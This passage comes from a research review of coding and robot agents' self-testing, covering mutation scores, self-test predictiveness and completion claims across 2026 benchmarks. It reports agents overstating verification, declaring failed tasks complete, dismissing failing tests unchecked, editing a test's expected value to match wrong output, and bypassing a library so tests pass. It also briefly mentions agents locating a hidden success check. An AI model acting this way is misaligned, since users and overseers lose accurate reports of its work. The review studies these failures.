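    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5

assert shipping(80, False) == 0
assert shipping(20, False) == 5
```

Both tests pass, and between them they execute every line. But they kill only two of these four mutants:

| Planted bug | Result |
|---|---|
| `or` becomes `and` | Killed: the $80 order now pays $5 |
| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | Killed: the $20 order now ships free |
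| `>=` becomes `>` | Survives: no test uses an order of exactly $50 |
| `member or` disappears | Survives: no test uses a member |

The mutation score is 50%. Two more tests, for an order of exactly $50 and for a member's $20 order, would raise it to 100%.

Researchers also have to exclude tests that are wrong. A test that expects the $80 order to cost $7 would fail on all four mutants, but it would also fail on the correct program. Researchers therefore call a test valid only if the correct program passes it, and count only valid tests in the mutation score.

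Agents sometimes stop well before their tests have run all the code. *SCATE* (2026) describes a session in which Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, reported that its tests were "generated and verified" when they had run only 31% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision.

### Good programs and weaker tests

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the written specifications of 165 open-source command-line applications and asked for a complete set of tests for each. The agents couldn't see the code. The researchers had prepared an average of 74 mutants per application, which are altered versions that each break one requirement. In a separate trial, the same agents built the applications from the same specifications, and the researchers ran the benchmark's reference tests on the results.

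| Model | Mutants killed | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

On average, 88% of the tests were valid, so the agents mostly understood what the programs should do. The tests missed bugs because they left out cases. For example, one application has a search command that must accept several files, and a mutant of it ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught the bug by testing the command with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one and missed the bug.

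Some tests cover the right case but check too little. Another mutant of the same application produced a script for the wrong command shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands. The wrong script also met both conditions.

Unclear specifications don't explain the low scores. When Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of each program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Raising its reasoning setting from lowest to highest helped more, increasing the share of mutants it killed from 31.3% to 46.5% at about five times the cost. At the default setting, its test suites were about a fifth as large as the reference suites.

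Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". The table supports only a weaker claim, because its first and last columns use different scales. The researchers designed mutants that few tests would catch, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. The reference suite kills every mutant only because the researchers built the mutants to fail its tests. A score of 55% therefore doesn't mean that an agent would miss 45% of real bugs. A program that passes 92.7% of 679 reference tests (the median number) still fails about 50 of them, and the mutation score doesn't show how many of those failures the agent's own tests would have caught.

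People's tests miss many bugs too. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), human-written tests killed 57% of the mutants, compared with 75% for tests by Claude, 65% for tests by Cursor and 55% for tests by Codex. So agents may test about as well as many programmers, but their tests still miss enough bugs to be a problem if nobody else checks the code.

### What a passing self-test predicts

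A more direct approach is to check whether an agent's code is correct when it passes the agent's own tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FEATUREARC* with ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers, most of them at Tencent, took 73 features from the histories of real software projects and divided each into 2 to 10 stages, each extending the one before. The agents built each feature in a single session, one stage at a time. Hidden tests checked the new behavior after every stage, but the agents never learned the results.

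| | All stages that passed the hidden tests | Those ending with a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a stage that passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a stage that failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The self-test passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only slightly more than half of these stages passed the hidden tests. The odds of passing the hidden tests were 1.02 to 1 across all stages and 1.11 to 1 among those with a passing self-test. A passing self-test therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, even lower than the 1.25 for the completion claims of the invented agent at the start of this report.

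A failing self-test was not very informative either, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with one passed the hidden tests. The gap between 52.7% and 45.2% might also come from differences between the stages. On an easy stage, more agents will pass their own tests and more will pass the hidden ones, even if the self-tests find nothing. An invented example with ten agents and two stages shows the effect:

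| | Self-test passed | Self-test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy stage | 6 of 8 correct (75%) | 1 of 2 correct (50%) |
| Hard stage | 1 of 5 correct (20%) | 1 of 5 correct (20%) |
| All runs pooled | 7 of 13 correct (54%) | 2 of 7 correct (29%) |
| Average of the two stages | 47.5% | 35% |

Pooling the runs gives a gap of 25 percentage points, partly because most of the passing self-tests come from the easy stage. Comparing agents within each stage and then averaging the stages with equal weight reduces the gap to 12.5 points.

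Wang and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, using the 161 stages in which at least one agent ended with a passing self-test and at least one with a failing one. The average success rate was 52.9% with a passing self-test and 47.9% with a failing one, a gap of only five points. Even this gap may overstate how well self-tests predict success, because the method doesn't match the agents by ability, and a stronger agent may be more likely both to pass its self-test and to succeed. The comparison also included only about two failing self-tests per stage, so chance could account for much of the gap.

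These figures measure what a user can learn from the final test result, not how much testing helped the agent along the way. An agent that sees a test fail will often fix the code, and the stage then ends with a passing test. The remaining failures are mostly ones the agent ignored. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It had confirmed this in only 23 of these cases, by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage. Some of the dismissals were probably correct, which would help explain why so many of these stages passed.

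The self-tests' coverage mattered more than whether they passed. Wang and colleagues, again comparing agents on the same stage, found that agents succeeded 50.4% of the time when their checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification and 38.5% when they covered only some. Even with full coverage, an agent can check the right behavior against the wrong expected result.

The first author examined 60 stages in which the agent's checks had covered every criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In all 60, the agent could have known about the first expectation that its code failed to meet. A specification stated that expectation explicitly in 34 stages, while it followed from the specifications in another 12 and from the existing code in 14.

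Self-tests are especially unlikely to catch a mismatch with other people's code. In 228 of the failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile because of something the agent had done, most often a missing name or a wrong type. An agent's own test calls a function by whatever name the agent gave it, so the test runs even if that name is wrong.

### Errors left over from earlier stages

Stages after a failed stage seldom succeeded, and even those with a passing self-test succeeded only 24.5% of the time. The code the agent was building on explains this low rate more than the tests do, since a defect from an earlier stage was at least partly responsible for 72.9% of the failed later stages.

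Agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. LLM judges assigned these labels, and a person who checked 60 agreed with 56. When agents did notice an error, they usually fixed it (34 times out of 50), so the main difficulty was noticing errors.

The agents had little reason to recheck their earlier work, because the user had not complained and their own tests had usually passed. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing, regardless of whether the previous stage had failed. Like the other agents, it mainly tested the new request, so errors accumulated. The ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the complete feature worked at the end in only 28.5% of runs.

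Much of this problem would disappear if the user reported failures between stages. The experiment shows what happens when the user relies on the agent to find its own mistakes.

### When the test repeats the code's mistake

A test can only expose a misunderstanding if its expected result doesn't share it. Suppose the agent that wrote the shipping function had misread "$50 or more" as "more than $50". It would write `total > 50` in the function, and might carefully add a test for the borderline case:

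```python
assert shipping(50, False) == 5
```

This test passes, but the customer with a $50 order pays for shipping that should be free. Mutation testing on the agent's own program wouldn't help. If it changed `>` to `>=`, which is the correct operator, the test would fail, and that failure would count as catching a bug.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found a real case of this in engineering software. Their agents wrote programs for finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into many small pieces. One task concerned a metal that becomes harder to deform once it starts to yield. Kimi K3 misinterpreted one of the material's parameters and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. Its program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

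The researchers examined 249 incorrect programs that agents had submitted. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's expected results shared an error or an unchecked assumption. Two other weaknesses were much more common, and many submissions had both. In 73.1%, the tests left out relevant situations. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have, such as the symmetry of a matrix.

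Occasionally the agent's test was right at first. In another task, Kimi K3's test had the correct expected value, but its program produced a different one. Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the program's wrong output, and the test then passed. Hamdi and colleagues found that agents had accommodated a discrepancy by changing the test or how they read its result in 12% of the submissions.

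All of these percentages describe submissions already known to be wrong, so they don't measure how often agents test badly in general. They also depend on LLM judges, and the three initial judges agreed on the complete set of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases. A fourth model decided the others.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) gives better evidence that the code itself makes models write worse tests. The researchers collected faulty solutions to short Python problems and asked five models, most of them small, to write tests for them. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find.

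The tests ran about 95–99% of the lines in both cases, so code coverage didn't explain the difference. When a model could see the code, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points. The models apparently based their tests' expected results on the code. Asking them to reason step by step, or to review their tests afterward, didn't remove the disadvantage.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that developers of test-writing systems often grade tests by whether they pass and how much of the changed code they run. A test that expects the faulty behavior can score well on both measures. If it stays in the project, it will fail when somebody fixes the bug.

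### Confirmatory self-testing

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and write checks that reject correct work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write verifiers, programs that decide whether any proposed solution is acceptable. The 222 tasks covered tool calls, database changes and software repairs. Before finishing, an agent could try its verifier on sample solutions it had made up.

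Across 19 models in the same harness, the verifiers rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed in detail, about 90% of the wrong rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution, valid or invalid, in the benchmark's hidden tests for their task.

Some agents had tried their verifier on a correct solution and still missed the problem. In one task, the verifier had to judge repairs to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent's verifier rejected any repair that changed files in one folder, although the task allowed such changes and all four valid solutions made them. The agent tested the verifier on sample repairs that changed only files outside that folder, so the verifier accepted them.

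Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing". The agent confirms that its verifier accepts a solution the agent already had in mind, but never tries a different solution that the task also permits. More samples of the same kind won't reveal the verifier's unjustified rule, and neither will invalid samples, because a verifier can reject a bad repair for the wrong reason. To find the rule, the agent would have to go back to the task, ask what else it allows, and test that.

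The researchers attributed wrong rejections by 16 verifiers to particular rules. Eight of the verifiers had passed this kind of self-test. The agents behind the other eight never got a correct sample accepted, and said so in their final messages. The researchers chose the cases to explain known failures, mostly by GPT-6 Astra, so the even split doesn't indicate how common each problem is.

### Whether agents that write more tests do better

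For most models, Chen and colleagues found only small differences in how often agents wrote tests between the tasks they solved and those they failed. If self-written tests were very effective, we might expect agents to write them more often in the tasks they solved.

| Model | Issues resolved | Wrote tests when it resolved the issue | Wrote tests when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 84.9% | 79.7% |
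| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 92.3% | 82.5% |

Agents may test more when an issue is difficult, so this comparison can't establish that tests are useless. Chen and colleagues therefore also changed the instructions. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it began doing so in 93% of the tasks but still resolved 359 of the 500 issues, the same number as before. Given the same instruction, Gemini 3 Pro went from 371 to 366. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 317 to 304 and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner fell from 300 to 291.

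None of these changes is statistically significant, but the two models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse. The data for Kimi K2 Thinking are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly, so the experiment measures the effect of writing new test files, not of testing in general. Writing those files seems to have given Kimi only a small benefit for about twice the input tokens.

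The files made so little difference partly because many of them contain few checks. In the issues it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and five that compared a value with an expected one. A printed value can help an agent understand what a program is doing, but the program doesn't stop when the value is wrong, so the agent has to recognize the error itself, as with any silent fault.

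### Where self-testing helps

Tests can improve an agent's work if they are good and if the agent can't adjust them to fit its code. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two agents. A test agent reads the reported issue and the unrepaired code, then writes a test. The harness accepts the test only if the unrepaired code fails it. A repair agent then fixes the code and can revise it up to five times in response to the test results, but can't change the test.

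In one case, a function in the Django web framework was supposed to reject a certain input if it had the wrong type. The repair agent's first version skipped the check when the input was an empty list. The separately written test included an empty list, and the repair agent corrected the code. If the same agent had also written the test, it might well have missed the empty list again.

These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, the same 500 issues that Chen and colleagues used:

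| Repair agent | Author of the tests | Resolved without tests | Resolved with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 | 81.5% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-35B | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5.6 | 61.2% | 65.3% |

GPT-5.6 resolved about 21 more issues, a gain of 4.2 percentage points, with tests that another session of the same model had written. It gained about twice as much, 8.2 points, when Tao and colleagues gave it feedback from the benchmark's tests. On SWE-bench Pro, where an issue typically involves more separate requirements, the model-written tests added only 0.7 points, compared with 11.8 for the benchmark's tests.

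Self-written tests were harmful for the smaller Qwen model. Only 22% of them failed on the unrepaired code and passed on a correct repair, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's tests. A bad test leads the repair agent to try to meet a requirement that doesn't exist. After Tao and colleagues trained the Qwen model to write tests, the share that met both criteria rose to 62%, and using these tests raised the untrained repair agent's success rate to 64.1%.

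Separating the two agents doesn't make their errors independent. Both can misread the issue in the same way, just as independently written versions of a program sometimes fail together. The repair agent can also write code that passes the test without doing what the user requested, a risk with any test that someone else supplies. Part of the gain may also come from the extra computation, since the comparison agents that worked without tests got no additional attempts.

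Simply running the code also helps, because even an agent that doesn't know the right answer can notice a crash. In the finite element study, Hamdi and colleagues compared models that had to write a program in one attempt with models that could run and revise it. With the simpler of two harnesses, success rates rose in 41 of 102 combinations of model and task and fell in 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash's overall success rate doubled, from 32.9% to 65.9%. This harness accepted a program only if the agent's last run had finished without an error, yet 146 of the 501 accepted programs (29%) were wrong.

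Hamdi and colleagues then tried a separate tester. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the specification without seeing the source code. The estimated chance of getting a task right three times in a row was 88.8%, the highest in the study. GPT-6 Astra had scored 68.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 79.4% when each worked alone without running code. The study didn't test either model working alone with the ability to run code, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the second agent. Six of the 85 programs the tester approved were wrong.

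## Code that passes the tests but is not what the user requested

Agents' own tests miss a lot, and even an accurate suite supplied to them covers only part of what a user wants. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave coding agents such a suite and then examined whether the agents had delivered what the task required.

Two agents had to rebuild a Microsoft data table, with sortable rows and resizable columns, as a library of reusable parts that other developers could import. The original is for React, and the new version had to be for Angular, another framework for web interfaces. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

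The researchers scored each result with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests need a demo, a small application that shows the table. Normally the demo would call the library. The agents worked under three conditions:

- **No tests.** The agent had to find its own way to check its work. The researchers ran the 222 tests afterward, using demos they had written themselves.
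- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests and see which ones passed, but not their code. Its instructions described the tests as an aid, "not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning.** The instructions told the agent to verify its work with the tests, and to stop when they passed and it had covered the task's requirements.

A score can't show whether the demo uses the library, so the researchers also audited the code. They recorded whether the library could handle row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation, and whether the demo called the library for each. They then confirmed the findings with an ablation, in which they replaced a piece of the library with code that does nothing and reran the relevant tests. If the tests still passed, the demo didn't need that piece.

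| Condition | Agent | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Runs with library code unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | Researchers' demo |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | Researchers' demo |
| Tests with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
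| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries but left out between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviors. They checked their work with unit tests, which run pieces of code without clicking or dragging anything. One Claude agent, whose library failed 33 of the 222 tests, considered a browser test but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

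When the agents had the tests, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221 of them. The exception was a GPT-5.5 agent that never ran the tests. But in seven of these runs, the demo did some of the library's work itself. The researchers audited four pieces of the library's work in each of 12 runs, 48 in total. The library's version was unused for 12 pieces and missing for eight. Disabling the 12 unused versions changed no test results.

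### A column that resizes without the library

Suppose a column is 150 pixels wide, with a minimum width of 80, and a user drags its edge 100 pixels to the left. The column should stop at 80. In simplified form, two of the delivered demos handle this as follows:

```typescript
// Claude's demo calls the library, which enforces the minimum
this.sizing.setColumnWidth(column, newWidth);

// GPT-5.5's demo does the arithmetic itself
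this.widths[column] = Math.max(this.minWidths[column], newWidth);
```

The column looks the same on screen, and both runs passed all 222 tests. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed for Claude's version, but all 29 still passed for GPT-5.5's version.

In its final message, GPT-5.5 listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among its deliverables and reported that 222 tests had passed. Both statements were true, but the tests never ran those services, so a developer who imports the resizing service gets code that may not work. In another run, GPT-5.5 reported "standalone table primitives" but had written a single 1,758-line application file and no library.

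### Whether the request was clear

Ma and colleagues argue that the agents had little excuse for misunderstanding the request. Every run used the same task file, which asked for reusable building blocks, not "monolithic demos", and listed services for sorting and selection. The agent could choose the internal design but was not permitted to leave out a listed service. The 222 tests covered only the table's behavior. A check that covered the whole request would have rejected the code because libraries were missing.

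The unused libraries are less clear-cut. No instruction said that the demo had to call the library, although that is the usual purpose of such a demo. Finding this problem takes an intent check, which here means checking whether another developer could rely on the library. The Claude agents that had the tests also left out other things that a library's users would expect. All three Claude agents without the tests wrote unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package, but none of the six with the tests wrote either, even when the demo used the library properly.

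The wording of the instructions may have mattered, since Claude bypassed its library only when the warning was absent. But the researchers changed several other lines at the same time, so the warning may not be the reason. The best evidence that the agent is at fault is that GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in two of three runs despite the warning, while Claude used its library every time under the same instructions. The experiment covers one task, with three runs per agent in each condition, so it shows that this failure happens but not how often.

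### Checks that repeat a misreading

An agent may also test its work against its own misreading of the request, as Kimi K3 did in the finite element study. The usual evidence for this comes from Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of 74 difficult command-line tasks. The benchmark's announcement reports that the best agents pass about 34% of the tasks, but it doesn't analyze the failures.

Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, tested ten combinations of model and harness on 45 hard tasks, with eight attempts per task for each combination. The attempts produced 2,980 failures attributable to the agent. In 65.4% of these, the agent ran a check, took the result as a pass and reported success. The analysis comes from Turing, a company that contributed tasks to the benchmark and supplies training and evaluation data. It used tasks from Turing's own set rather than the official 74.

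| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ran a check | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Agent claimed success | 80.6% | 84.3% |

The likelihood ratio of a claim is 80.6 / 84.3 = 0.96, so a claim of success was very slight evidence against success. These figures pool all models and tasks, which may hide more informative claims by some models.

One assignment required a program to produce the same output however it divided its work into parallel tasks. The agent ran the program 100 times and correctly reported that the outputs were identical, but every run divided the work the same way.

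Park attributes such cases to a misreading shared by the solution and the check. This is plausible, but Park's figure of 38.4% for failures caused by misreading is weak evidence of how common misreading is. Each of the 45 tasks appears to have been assigned one main kind of reasoning failure, and 18 of them (40%) were assigned misreading, so the figure largely reflects the choice of tasks. In about half of the failures, the agent instead missed a requirement or numerical threshold that the task stated explicitly. For example, one agent never calculated the forecast error that it was supposed to keep below a limit. An outcome check taken directly from the instructions could have caught that.

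Some apparent misreadings may also result from flaws in the task. Terminal-Bench later fixed 19 official tasks that were unreliable or poorly specified, though these may not overlap with Turing's 45 tasks.

Other studies support the pattern more than the explanation. In 184 of 300 failed requests (61%) in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. In 93 of those 184, however, the passing tests were the project's existing suite, so the agent's misreading can't explain why they passed. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) finds that agents are wrong in 5.5% of their claims about what a task requires and 13.5% of their claims about how the code works. When agents misread a requirement, they usually apply it to too many or too few cases, which was also the most common kind of misreading in Turing's data.

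Asking the agent to review its work may not help if it still accepts the reasoning behind the mistake. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that first considered a correct design, then chose one that could overwrite data it was supposed to preserve. Its code failed two of 69 tests. When the agent had to report its choice as an advisor before writing any code, it reconsidered and passed all 69. Romero Calvo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, also describe agents that reach correct solutions and then reason their way to rejecting them, but give no figures. They work at Scale AI, another company that contributed tasks and sells such data.

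### Whether clarifying questions help

Rereading the instruction can't help if it doesn't contain the answer. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents can ask the user. The researchers took 200 database and operating-system tasks and 150 tasks that use online services. At least two of three reference models had solved each task. The researchers then introduced a flaw into each request. A simulated user with one of five personalities knew the original intention and answered the agent's questions.

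The table gives the average success of seven models on the database and operating-system tasks. With the original requests, the average was 84%.

| Flaw in the request | Example | No questions allowed | Questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Leaves out the date of a football game | 41% | 60% |
| Ambiguous wording | Says "deciding methods" when the table entry is "decision" | 46% | 61% |
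| False premise | Mentions a film festival that doesn't exist | 50% | 59% |
| Obscured goal | Begins with a remark about the stock market | 48% | 56% |

(The paper prints two conflicting sets of results for GPT-5.2. These averages use the set that agrees with its main results.)

Success dropped without clarifying questions partly because Bao and colleagues told the model that wrote the flawed requests to make them unsolvable without clarification. The gains from asking are more informative. They were largest for missing details, which a user can supply in a few words, but success did not fully recover for any kind of request. It also depended on the user's cooperation, averaging 57% with a user who avoided giving details and more than 67% with a logical or impulsive one.

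Agents often went ahead when they should have asked first. They did this in more than 70% of cases where the request had a missing detail or a false premise and the task involved a high-risk tool.

On the tasks that use online services, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 stayed roughly level when they were allowed to ask questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 51% to 2% on requests with an obscured goal, and Llama 4 fell from 56% to 7%. These results don't support Bao and colleagues' claim that allowing questions made performance worse across the board. In the cases the researchers examined, a model began writing malformed tool calls once questions were allowed, or gave up after an error without asking anything. The drops therefore probably have more to do with how these older models handled the option to ask than with the users' answers.

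Newer models do much better on software projects when they ask questions first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further contact. It passes only if the software meets every tested requirement.

| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Given all the requirements |
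|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking questions. The instructions required agents to clarify important details, so the results show what asking can achieve but not whether agents would ask unprompted. A second model also corrected the client's answers before the agent saw them, which made the answers more reliable than most real clients' would be.

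Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents described it incorrectly 3–6% of the time. Each task has about five requirements, so an agent with an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding each one would get at least one wrong in about 23% of tasks (1 − 0.95⁵).

*Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions, partly because the answers add irrelevant information. The extra questions also take up the user's time.

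### When the user doesn't know either

Asking the user questions helps little when the user is unaware of a requirement. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to add a retry for payments because the checkout keeps timing out. Most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, but the agent could find it in the logs.

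The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind and told the agents to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed. The eight strongest models still had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when the instruction listed every requirement. Kimi-K3, for example, fell from 75% to 22%. The drop is partly due to the study's design, since the shorter instructions covered at most two of the five requirements. Kimi-K3's success rate rose to 59% when the user could report problems and the agent could submit up to four times.

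Users often give incomplete instructions. In 100 real coding sessions, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project.

In 21 of 100 audited failed runs, the agent replayed a recorded case and the output showed that the code violated a requirement, but the agent never changed the code to meet it.

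## Language-model agents that declare robot tasks finished too soon

Agents that control robot arms often receive camera images showing that they have failed but don't act on them, like a coding agent that replays a failing case and changes nothing. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, on 30 manipulation tasks. When the agents failed, they usually declared the task complete, though the last images they had received often showed the failure.

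The tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance, playing back a tune on a xylophone and inserting a graphics card. Bai and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, mainly wanted to compare 13 interfaces for commanding a robot. Some make the agent specify joint angles, while others offer ready-made skills such as picking up an object. The agent either issues one action at a time or writes short programs that combine several. Claude Code's success rate in simulation ranged from 45% to 81%, depending on the interface.

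### Why reaching the goal doesn't end the episode

A RUIBench episode ends when the agent declares completion, gives up, or runs out of turns or time. Reaching the goal doesn't end the episode or alert the agent, so the agent has to judge for itself when it has finished. A separate program uses the objects' recorded positions to check whether the task succeeded, and the agent never sees the result. The researchers can then compare the agent's claim with the outcome.

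Other robot tests detect success automatically, so the agent doesn't have to. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) used a benchmark that checks for success after every small movement and ends the episode once the task is finished. An agent that calls "done" is always wrong, because a finished task would already have ended the episode. Of the 1,400 failures, 287 ended with "done" and 681 with the model giving up. The "done" count shows how often the models mistook an unfinished task for a finished one, but not whether they would have recognized a finished one.

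The score must also stay hidden from the agents. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions a study in which agents found a hidden success check within a single session. Bai and colleagues audit every session for attempts to reach the benchmark's internal files.

### What a claim was worth

For the analysis of completion claims, each agent attempted the 30 tasks in simulation once with each of the 13 interfaces, or 390 episodes per agent. Claude Code claimed completion in 94.6% of its episodes, and 26.0% of those claims were false. Codex claimed completion in 91.8%, and 21.8% of its claims were false. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex did so in 70.9%.

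These percentages are enough to recover the counts. For Claude Code, 94.6% of 390 is 369 claims, and 26.0% of those is 96 false claims. If 96 is 82.1% of the failures, then 117 episodes failed and 273 succeeded. The number of true claims is also 273 (369 − 96), so Claude Code claimed every one of its successes. The same calculation shows that Codex did too.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
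| Successes, all of them claimed | 273 | 280 |
| Failures claimed as successes | 96 | 78 |
| Failures without a claim | 21 | 32 |
| Likelihood ratio of a claim | 1.22 | 1.41 |

Both agents declared the task finished in every run that succeeded, but Claude Code also did so in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%. Such a declaration therefore raises the probability of success from 70.0% to 74.0% for Claude Code, and from 71.8% to 78.2% for Codex. Claude Code closely resembles the hypothetical agent at the start of this report.

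An agent's claim of success is even less likely to be true when the robot fails more often. Bai and colleagues also ran five of the tasks on a physical arm, where Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of episodes and Codex in 56.9%. They don't report how often the agents made false claims on the arm. If both agents claimed success as readily as they did in simulation, only about 44% of Claude Code's claims and 65% of Codex's would be true.

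One of the physical tasks was to stand dominoes in a row so that they would topple in a chain. When Claude Code moved the arm one action at a time, it took 27 replies and the chain fell as intended. On the same layout, it later placed the dominoes with programs and ended the episode after five replies, but the chain broke at the first domino.

### The same models in other robot tests

Two other studies with hidden scores found much lower rates, so the rates of 82.1% and 70.9% are not fixed traits of these models. In *ICLWorld*, a test by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a simulated two-armed robot has to follow an arbitrary rule, such as loading blocks into a box in a certain color order. In *CodeActionBench*, agents control a simulated two-armed robot through direct commands or Python programs.

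| Test | Model | Success rate | Failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUIBench | GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 71% |
| RUIBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 82% |
| ICLWorld | GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 24% |
| ICLWorld | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 56% |
| CodeActionBench | GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 15% (3 of 20) |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 49% | 34% (13 of 38) |
| CodeActionBench | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 45% | 27% (11 of 41) |

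Some of the difference may come from how obvious the failures are. The agents failed about three quarters of the robot runs in ICLWorld, and some of those failures were obvious. In one run, GPT-6 Astra lowered a block into a box, tried repeatedly to grasp it again when it didn't settle, then gave up and reported that it couldn't correct the block's position. The failures of an agent that succeeds more often may look more like successes.

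But that can't explain CodeActionBench, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded about as often as in RUIBench and made far fewer false claims. The difference may come partly from how a run ends. In CodeActionBench, agents call "done" whether they have finished or are stuck, and a success flag distinguishes the two cases. RUIBench has one function for completion and another for giving up. An agent that has carried out its plan might call the first without considering whether the plan worked. Neither study tested this, and their tasks and tools also differ.

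In all three tests, the Claude models claimed success in a larger share of their failed runs than GPT-6 Astra did. The gap in CodeActionBench is wider than it appears in the table, because many of Opus 5's failed runs hit a limit before the model could make any claim. Among failed runs where the model gave an explicit verdict, Opus 5 claimed success in 48% with either harness, compared with 18% for GPT-6 Astra.

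### What the last images showed

Bai and colleagues tested whether the camera images showed the failures that agents had falsely reported as successes. They gave a fresh session of GPT-6 Astra only the task instruction and the last images from every camera that the agent had received before declaring completion, and asked it whether the task had succeeded. It recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex was also running GPT-6 Astra, so the model often recognized failures in images it had already received when it declared the task complete.

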